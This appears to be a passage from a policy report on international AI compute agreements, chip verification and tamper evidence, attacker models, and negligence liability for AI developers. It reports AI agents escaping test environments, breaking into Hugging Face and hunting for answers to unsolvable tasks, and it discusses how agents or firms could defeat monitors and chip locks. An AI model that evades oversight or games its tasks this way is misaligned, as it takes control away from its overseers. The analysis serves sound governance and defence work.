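| Aim | Superintelligence in about 2040 | No superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades |
| Limit | A capability ceiling that both powers raise together | No training above 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips | 98.5% of existing chips in inspected sites | Every group above 16 H100s in monitored sites |
| Research | Published | Restricted |
| Response to a breach | The rival can destroy chips added since the deal | Diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the project |

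The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that could admit other powers later. Its authors believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist and that further progress in AI would weaken it. They give no total cost. The largest loss would be whatever benefits more advanced AI would have brought in the meantime. They argue that this loss is acceptable because even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 might reasonably prefer a narrower agreement.

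Alexander worries that a long delay would prolong other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to reduce. He also doubts that a treaty would last that long. The last American–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, New START, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. If he is right about treaties, the MIRI agreement might end before anyone learns to build superintelligence safely. MIRI would reply that a rising ceiling leaves the world closer to superintelligence when the agreement fails.

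The two schemes treat research in opposite ways, which readers debated in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One wanted penalties for sharing advanced methods, because somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on large data centres useless. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess risks and developers' safety arguments. Another reader noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly and neither could tell whether the other had. Secrecy seems the better policy if such an algorithm is likely, since no one could withdraw it once it was public. If most progress depends on large-scale compute, as another commenter believes, publication does less harm and makes cheating easier to notice.

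### A smaller programme for one country

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress published a report responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies urged the United States to build the tools for an international slowdown. The report's 23 recommendations would prepare the government to negotiate a slowdown agreement, and most would be useful even if the government never needed one. The institute doesn't ask any government to limit training yet.

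One recommendation is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The Institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for the centre. The centre would join industry in a consortium to develop verification equipment. The consortium would lend hardware to researchers, who struggle to test their designs because a single AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million.

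The consortium would also hold a contest in which each team ran a small cluster under a mock agreement. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The results would provide evidence that the schemes above lack, since their estimates of coverage and detection come mostly from calculation. The consortium would then build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Until the equipment was ready, intelligence agencies would look for foreign data centres with their own methods.

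Another group of recommendations would extend the American lead, which the Institute puts at about eight months and attributes to a tenfold advantage in compute. It thinks that tighter export controls and better protection against copying might in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. American companies could then be more cautious, and the government would have more to offer in negotiations. One risk is that very strict controls would speed up the rival's own chip industry, as they do in a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues that Ansari describes. A separate Chinese supply chain would weaken the manufacturing bottleneck on which both treaty schemes depend.

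The Institute nevertheless wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to discuss verification methods and draw up joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI. The guidelines would not commit either country to a limit. The report warns that without better technology, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. The MIRI agreement would start with roughly these measures.

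### Which parts exist

Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms gives a fairly discouraging answer about treaties. He rates a mechanism as deployable if working systems or prototypes exist, and as near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research. Others need research because nobody has built a prototype, and a few are speculative. The ratings most relevant to the two treaty schemes are:

| Mechanism | Rating |
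|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Deployable |
| Monitoring chip factories and restricting their equipment | Deployable, but near-term for a comprehensive system |
| Chip registry and software location checks | Near-term |
| Counting compute on the chip | Needs research |
| Proving what a training run did | Needs research |
| Claims certified by a FlexHEG processor | Needs research |
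| Hardware off-switches | Needs research |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative |

Ansari puts six of these at the core of a multilateral treaty. Inspections and supply-chain controls are at least partly available. The other four (compute counters, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches) need research. National regulation can do without them, because a government can run a reporting and licensing system with cloud companies' records, customer checks and the power to have accounts suspended.

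He expects the missing mechanisms to take six to eight years or more. He also estimates that the concentration of chipmaking, which lets governments insist on new designs, could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. The controls could therefore be ready only after governments have lost the power to require them.

These dates don't necessarily contradict Plan A's schedule of one to two years. Auditors could attach monitoring devices to existing data centres much sooner than manufacturers could replace the chips. The off-switches are harder to reconcile with that schedule, because manufacturers would have to build them into new chips or the two governments would have to rely on data centres in third countries. The ratings are Ansari's own judgements, based on published work rather than a survey of engineers, and companies or intelligence agencies may have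 made progress they haven't disclosed.

### Ordinary regulation or mass surveillance

Alexander thinks most of Plan A is routine. Under the rules he lists on Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. He describes people in the technology industry claiming that only a world dictatorship could enforce such a system, and being told that governments have regulated eggs or milk this way for fifty years.

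The comparison works well for factories and large data centres, because there are few of them, companies own them, and counting chips reveals little about anyone's private life. It works less well for the computations run inside data centres. A milk inspector tests for known bacteria, but an AI inspector has to decide whether a computation is dangerous, and might see trade secrets or customers' data in the process.

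Some critics doubt that anyone can separate dangerous computing from the rest. Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Puri argues that some small models pose serious risks despite being well below the usual thresholds, and that lowering the thresholds enough to catch them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

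Both schemes avoid Mueller's conclusion by regulating clusters by size instead of purpose. An inspector doesn't need to know what a cluster is for if the law covers every cluster above a certain size. As long as dangerous training needs large clusters, only their owners face inspection. As dangerous training becomes possible on smaller clusters, a government has to choose between missing dangerous runs and inspecting ever smaller machines. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that Plan A says further restrictions might be necessary if consumer demand for compute grows rapidly.

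The MIRI agreement would be more intrusive from the start. A limit of 16 H100s could affect university departments and small firms, and interviewing thousands of researchers would treat them more like nuclear scientists than like workers in an ordinary regulated industry. The agreement is meant to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible, but officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to study.

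A registry or licensing office would also give power to whoever ran it. Sastry and colleagues, whose concerns Ansari summarises, warn that oppressive officials could misuse that power. Large AI companies might persuade officials to exclude smaller competitors, and countries with little compute would have little say. In Plan A's scenario, other countries accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers without a real vote.

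Plan A's defenders answer that an unregulated race concentrates power too. The Institute for Progress describes how a company that automated its own research could keep far more capable models than the public had and gain a large economic or political advantage. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would have similarly capable models, and each country would regulate its own firms instead of submitting to a single world regulator. This would limit the power of any one company or office, but it would do less to limit the joint power of the American and Chinese governments, which would control the chip supply and decide when to raise the ceiling.

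### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise of both treaties in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They argue that attempts to restrict AI to a few organisations are hard to enforce and create single points of failure, since everyone depends on the same few models. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or stealing passwords. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, for example in the software that filters email.

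The Institute for Progress proposes using AI to repair flaws in widely used software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and spending $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early. It argues that a more resilient society could tolerate more capable AI before needing to slow development. These measures would help whether an attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all, and they don't require an agreement with a rival.

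Slow adoption gives society time to adapt only to dangers that come with adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage while still in testing, before any customer had adopted them. Better-defended servers might still have kept them out, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, though not their view of the timing.

Resilience is also harder to build against some attacks than others. A company can fix a software flaw in days once someone has found it, but the Institute warns that attackers have the advantage in biology, because AI can supply the knowledge they lack much faster than it can supply the factories, respirators and medicines that defenders need. Delaying the spread of a dangerous model would therefore help most in biology. But the Institute estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are eight months behind the frontier, which is a short time to build a stockpile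 for a whole country.

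## Which controls work against carelessness and which against evasion

An agreement covering the world's chips has to deal with allies, ordinary companies, criminals and hostile governments. Protection that stops one of them may be unnecessary or too weak against another, so engineers first decide whom a control has to withstand. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on a chip, including a company that only wants to avoid a regulation. A careless developer isn't an adversary in this sense unless it tries to defeat the control.

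### Three settings and three kinds of attacker

In their 2024 CNAS report on governable chips, Aarne, Fist and Withers named three levels of threat, which location checks also face. O'Gara and colleagues quote them as minimally adversarial (owners spend little and fear discovery), covertly adversarial (owners spend heavily but want to stay hidden) and openly adversarial (owners don't care who finds out).

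Ansari sorts attackers by who they are, which gives a better idea of their tools:

| Attacker | Likely attacks | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Altering firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded non-state group | Also working out a chip's secrets from its power use, or disturbing its voltage so that a check fails | Make cheating cost more than complying |
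| State | Also editing circuits, probing opened chips, planting a back door during manufacture | Leave evidence that an inspector can find |

The two schemes don't correspond exactly. A friendly government has a state's laboratories but may not want to attack its own chips. A company close to bankruptcy has modest tools but may no longer fear discovery.

Suppose a commercial firm owns 3,000 H100s with expired licences and wants to perform 10^25 FLOP. Renting that much compute legally would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so breaking the locks would save money only if it cost less than about $4,600 per chip. Opening and probing each chip in a laboratory would probably cost more than that. But if all the chips share a programming flaw that costs $5 million to find and almost nothing to reuse, breaking the locks would cost only about $1,700 per chip.

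States can afford the laboratory work, but Ansari thinks even they couldn't plausibly repeat it on thousands of chips. He worries more about a back door planted during design or manufacturing, because it would affect a whole production run. He also doubts that the tiny security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design leave enough room for defences against the middle group. Petrie hopes the design could eventually resist even a state that attacks it openly.

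### When visible tampering is enough

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can break it, and tamper-resistant if breaking it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. An attacker may be able to break a tamper-evident device, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply detect the damage.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for secure processors that check rules on the chip, set the highest standard by requiring that there be no technically viable way around the check, even through sophisticated physical tampering. That standard is hard to meet. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break the best enclosures now available, and attackers' equipment is getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes that reveal a chip's design and the ion beams that alter its circuits.

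Ansari proposes a more attainable standard, based on nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency can make it likely that a government diverting its own nuclear material will be detected, though it can't physically stop the diversion. If an owner visibly tampers with 3,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 100 at random has a 95% chance of noticing. An owner who fears discovery might therefore leave the chips alone, even if it could break every lock.

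Tamper evidence works only if the owner lets inspectors in, they arrive soon enough and discovery has consequences. For example, 3,000 H100s need about 96 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so an annual inspection could easily come after the run had ended. CNAS suggests using tamper-evident chips where occasional inspections are possible, then adding stronger protection later so that inspections are less necessary. If a government doesn't mind being discovered, a broken seal only lets other governments know about the tampering.

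A careless owner has no reason to tamper with the chip at all, so seals add little.

### Four cases

The kind of failure matters as much as the attacker's resources. The controls described so far would act at quite different moments in four cases:

| Case | Control most likely to help | When it acts | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory accidentally gives a test environment internet access | No network connection by default, and a monitor that can stop the test | Before the test, or soon after suspicious behaviour starts | Unknown flaws in the isolation, and alerts that staff dismiss |
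| A laboratory skips tests to beat a rival | Required approval by an independent auditor | Before staff or customers use the model | A completed but poor test |
| A small firm modifies an open-weight model without understanding the danger | Filtering of the original training data, and tests by websites that host models | Before the original release, or when the firm uploads its version | Dangers outside the filter, and models the firm never uploads |
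| A group hides a training run | Chip registry and location checks, and eventually chip licences | When the chips disappear, or when their licences expire | Chips missing from the registry, and older chips that need no licence |

In the first case, the customer, the chips and the amount of compute are all legal, so most hardware controls have nothing to detect. The simplest remedy is software that creates every test environment without a network connection unless two people request one, so that someone who forgets a setting still gets a safe environment. If the isolation fails anyway, a monitor under OpenAI's August rules should lead to a pause within about an hour. A weekly chip licence would be much too slow, because on average it would have more than three days left when the trouble began, which is long enough for the whole break-in at Hugging Face.

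A default is less useful against the laboratory that skips tests, because its managers know what they are omitting. To be deterred, they have to expect a penalty that outweighs the gain. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn the company an extra $100 million. California's fines are too small to deter it, but the European Union's could reach $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Early release would then stop being worthwhile if the chance of the maximum fine exceeded one in six. Requiring an auditor's approval before release would depend less on catching the company afterwards.

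The small firm is the hardest of the three careless developers to reach. It might sell advice on pesticides and be annoyed that an open-weight model with 70 billion weights refuses questions about poisons, so it trains the model on another 100 million tokens of chemistry and frank answers. This would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than four hours on eight H100s, and cost about $60. The EU's threshold is roughly 240,000 times higher, and eight chips are too few even for the MIRI agreement to cover. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who conclude that fine-tuning is too widespread for regulators to track.

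But this firm isn't hiding, and it might welcome a warning. A hosting website could automatically test each modified model for dangerous knowledge and explain the result to whoever uploaded it. The test wouldn't help if the firm ran the model only on its own server and never uploaded it. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data would still help in that case, though the method has limits.

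Warnings and safe defaults would not stop the group in the fourth case, because it would switch them off. Its chips would also be hard to detect by satellite, since 3,000 smuggled H100s would draw about 3.8 megawatts before cooling, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite surveillance becomes reliable. The best chance to catch the group comes earlier, when the chips stop responding to location checks. If the chips also needed weekly licences, they would stop working after the group had completed only about 7% of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

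### Do careless developers need only light controls?

These cases somewhat support the idea that careless developers need only light controls. Such developers don't attack the mechanism, so it can be fairly simple. An H100's built-in counters, for example, are quite good evidence unless the owner falsifies them. Ansari suggests adapting these counters for national regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and keeping sealed processors for international agreements. If carelessness causes most of the risk, governments could do a good deal without waiting years for new chips.

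A control for a careless developer can be light in the sense that it needs little protection against attack, but still be a heavy burden, because an outsider has to examine the developer's tests, question its staff and sometimes delay a release. A control against a group with smuggled chips needs much stronger protection, but nobody has to judge the quality of the group's safety tests before stopping it.

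Haste can also lead to evasion, even when a laboratory's managers don't want to harm anyone. A laboratory that has promised its investors a launch date might call a new model a minor update so that it can reuse an old test. It might also move work to computers without monitoring, or set an alarm's threshold so high that it rarely sounds. Volkswagen presumably didn't intend harm either, but it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution mainly during the test, as American regulators disclosed in 2015.

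Competition can spread this behaviour. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* warns that one company's irresponsible practices could weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. A regulator should therefore expect some well-meaning companies to cheat a little under pressure. Guarding against this costs much less than guarding against a state. Signed firmware, records that staff can't edit and occasional unannounced inspections would stop many of the easy ways to cheat.

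The AI system itself is a harder problem, because it can work against its safeguards even if everyone at the company is honest. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026 without help from their developer. Petrie cites possible power-seeking AI systems as one reason for wanting an off-switch. Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks suggests that neglect alone could produce such a system.

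Persistence helps an agent just as it helps a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand tries has about a 1% chance of failing at least once during ten accidents, but about a 63% chance if an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts to get past it. An agent can also learn from its failures, which makes it more likely to succeed than this calculation suggests.

An AI agent inside a data centre can't open a chip and edit its circuits. It would probably attack as Ansari's commercial firm would, by methods such as altering software and exploiting flaws, but it may be far more skilled and persistent. The controls therefore need strong software security even when the owner is trustworthy. The monitor and the stop command should run on separate machines, with passwords the agent can't obtain. A tamper-evident box around the chip wouldn't help, because the agent can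 attack without touching the chip.

### What a rule would have to spell out

A chip can't judge whether a developer has been careful enough, so a government that wanted hardware or software to enforce care would first need someone to turn "care" into requirements a machine could check.

For tests of hacking ability, a written standard might require:

- no outside network connection unless two named people approve it
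- an attempt to break out of the environment, by someone who didn't build it
- a pause if an alert remains unresolved after 30 minutes
- a way for the model to give up on an impossible task.

Software could enforce the network rule and the pause. It could also confirm that somebody had signed a report of the attempted break-out, but not that the person had investigated it carefully. Staff who wanted to avoid a pause could mark an alert as resolved after a quick look. The last requirement seems obvious now, but nobody might have thought of it before OpenAI's agents went looking for the answers to problems they couldn't solve. Such a standard would need frequent revision by people with access to reports of failures.

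*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) points out that the AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology lists broad principles such as safety, fairness and privacy, but leaves the choice of measurements and limits to human judgement. According to the framework itself, experts don't agree on reliable ways to measure these qualities. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have also struggled to build negligence cases against developers of ordinary software, because it is hard to say what the standard of care is.

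Choi sees some reason to expect more agreement about AI, because there are few leading developers and they use similar methods. A court could judge these developers by either of two standards. Under reasonable care, it asks what a prudent developer should do, and can find a whole industry at fault. Under customary care, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers, it asks whether the defendant departed from an established practice in the field. Choi leans towards customary care for AI because practices are changing fast and differ between uses. Courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices under that standard.

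The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests a problem with relying on custom. In the model, two hostile teams both settle on a low level of safety. If a court treated that level as the custom, it would find neither team at fault. Under a reasonable-care standard, the court could find both at fault, but only if it had some other basis for deciding what level was safe enough. Custom seems acceptable for judging technical choices on which careful experts differ, but much less acceptable for judging how many tests a company may skip when its rivals are skipping them too.

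### Suing for negligence

Courts can apply negligence law without a complete list of rules written in advance. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that failing to meet it caused an injury. Lawfare explains that under American law, developers already owe this duty to anyone their work foreseeably endangers, and that it covers how they build, store and release their systems. A jury can consider what the developer knew, what it did and what it might have done instead.

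In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence should be the main basis for suing AI developers. Negligence can cover models used only inside a company, stolen weights and models given away for free. Product liability, the law on defective goods, might not reach these cases because it focuses on commercial sale and distribution.

The law would still treat the four cases very differently. Victims of the misconfigured test could sue even if the laboratory had never released the model, although courts often reject claims for purely financial losses (Choi notes that data breaches are a partial exception). The laboratory that skipped its tests would owe nothing unless somebody got hurt, just as a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone isn't liable for negligence. Even then, the victim would have to show that the missing precautions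 would have prevented the injury.

Ignorance wouldn't excuse the small firm. Choi writes that under the ordinary standard, even an unpaid hobbyist would have to know what a reasonably prudent AI developer knows. But the firm might not have enough money to pay for the harm. The company that published the original model could argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the retrained version would do. Nobody can sue the hidden group until it is identified.

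Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that negligence law is too weak because a developer is liable only if it omitted a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A company that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan would close part of this gap by letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if it clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide. This would also help victims who can't find an expert witness, since many outside experts once worked for the big developers or depend on them for access to models.

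Some proposals would impose strict liability, making developers pay for certain harms whether or not they were careless. This avoids arguments over how much care is enough. Choi replies that strict liability encourages better precautions only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, it just penalizes them for releasing the product. Ramakrishnan adds that it could discourage developers from offering capabilities that benefit many people besides their customers.

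No form of liability works well for a harm that exceeds the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than its value, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend more than $100 million to remove the risk, although a precaution costing up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society.

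After an accident, a company that expects a ruinous legal judgment may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. Such a company is no longer merely careless and can't be expected to accept simple controls.

Ramakrishnan's other main concern is that liability can discourage developers from looking for danger, because a test that reveals a problem may later become evidence against the company that ran it. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to investigate and disclose harmful incidents, or that don't hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Another proposal would penalise a developer for leaving out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution would probably have prevented the disaster. That would weaken the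 incentive to race, because whenever one company adopted a better safeguard, rivals that didn't would face a greater legal risk.

He doubts these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet appeared.

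Negligence suits therefore work better alongside back-end controls than in place of them. A monitor can stop a test in progress, and a court can later examine the decision to ignore the monitor. Signed test records and logs would make carelessness easier to prove. That gives companies a reason to keep fewer of them, so a regulator would have to require them. Following an official standard should count in a developer's favour in court but, as Choi notes, wouldn't automatically prove that the developer had been careful.

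### False confidence and the burden on small firms

Controls can encourage people to take more risk. Suppose a new monitor cuts the chance of a serious escape from 1% to 0.5% per test. If the laboratory then runs three times as many tests because it trusts the monitor, the expected number of escapes rises by half, even though the monitor works as designed.

Governments could make a similar mistake with hardware. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined attackers may create a false sense of security and delay stronger protection. A regulator that tested today's chip security features only on cooperative companies might see years of correct reports and conclude that the features would also work against smugglers. CNAS recommends a harder test, with public prizes for finding flaws in those features.

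Controls also cost money, and the cost doesn't shrink in proportion to the developer's budget. If an annual audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $1 million, that is 0.1% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $5 million one. O'Gara and colleagues would therefore focus controls on the few frontier developers, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and largely leave universities and start-ups alone. This is sensible for rules about large training runs, but it exempts the firm that retrained an open-weight model for $60.

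Putting the main duties on the companies whose services that firm uses would be cheaper and far more sensible than sending it an auditor. The original developer could test how its model behaves after hostile retraining before publishing the weights, and hosting websites could offer free automatic tests. The small firm would then mainly need to read the warnings and act on them, and liability would give it a further reason to do so.

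High compliance costs can also cause the evasion that stronger locks are meant to prevent. A firm that could evade a rule for $500,000 would save money by complying if compliance cost $100,000, but by evading if it cost $1 million. In many cases, the regulator would do better to make compliance cheaper than to pay for a stronger lock.
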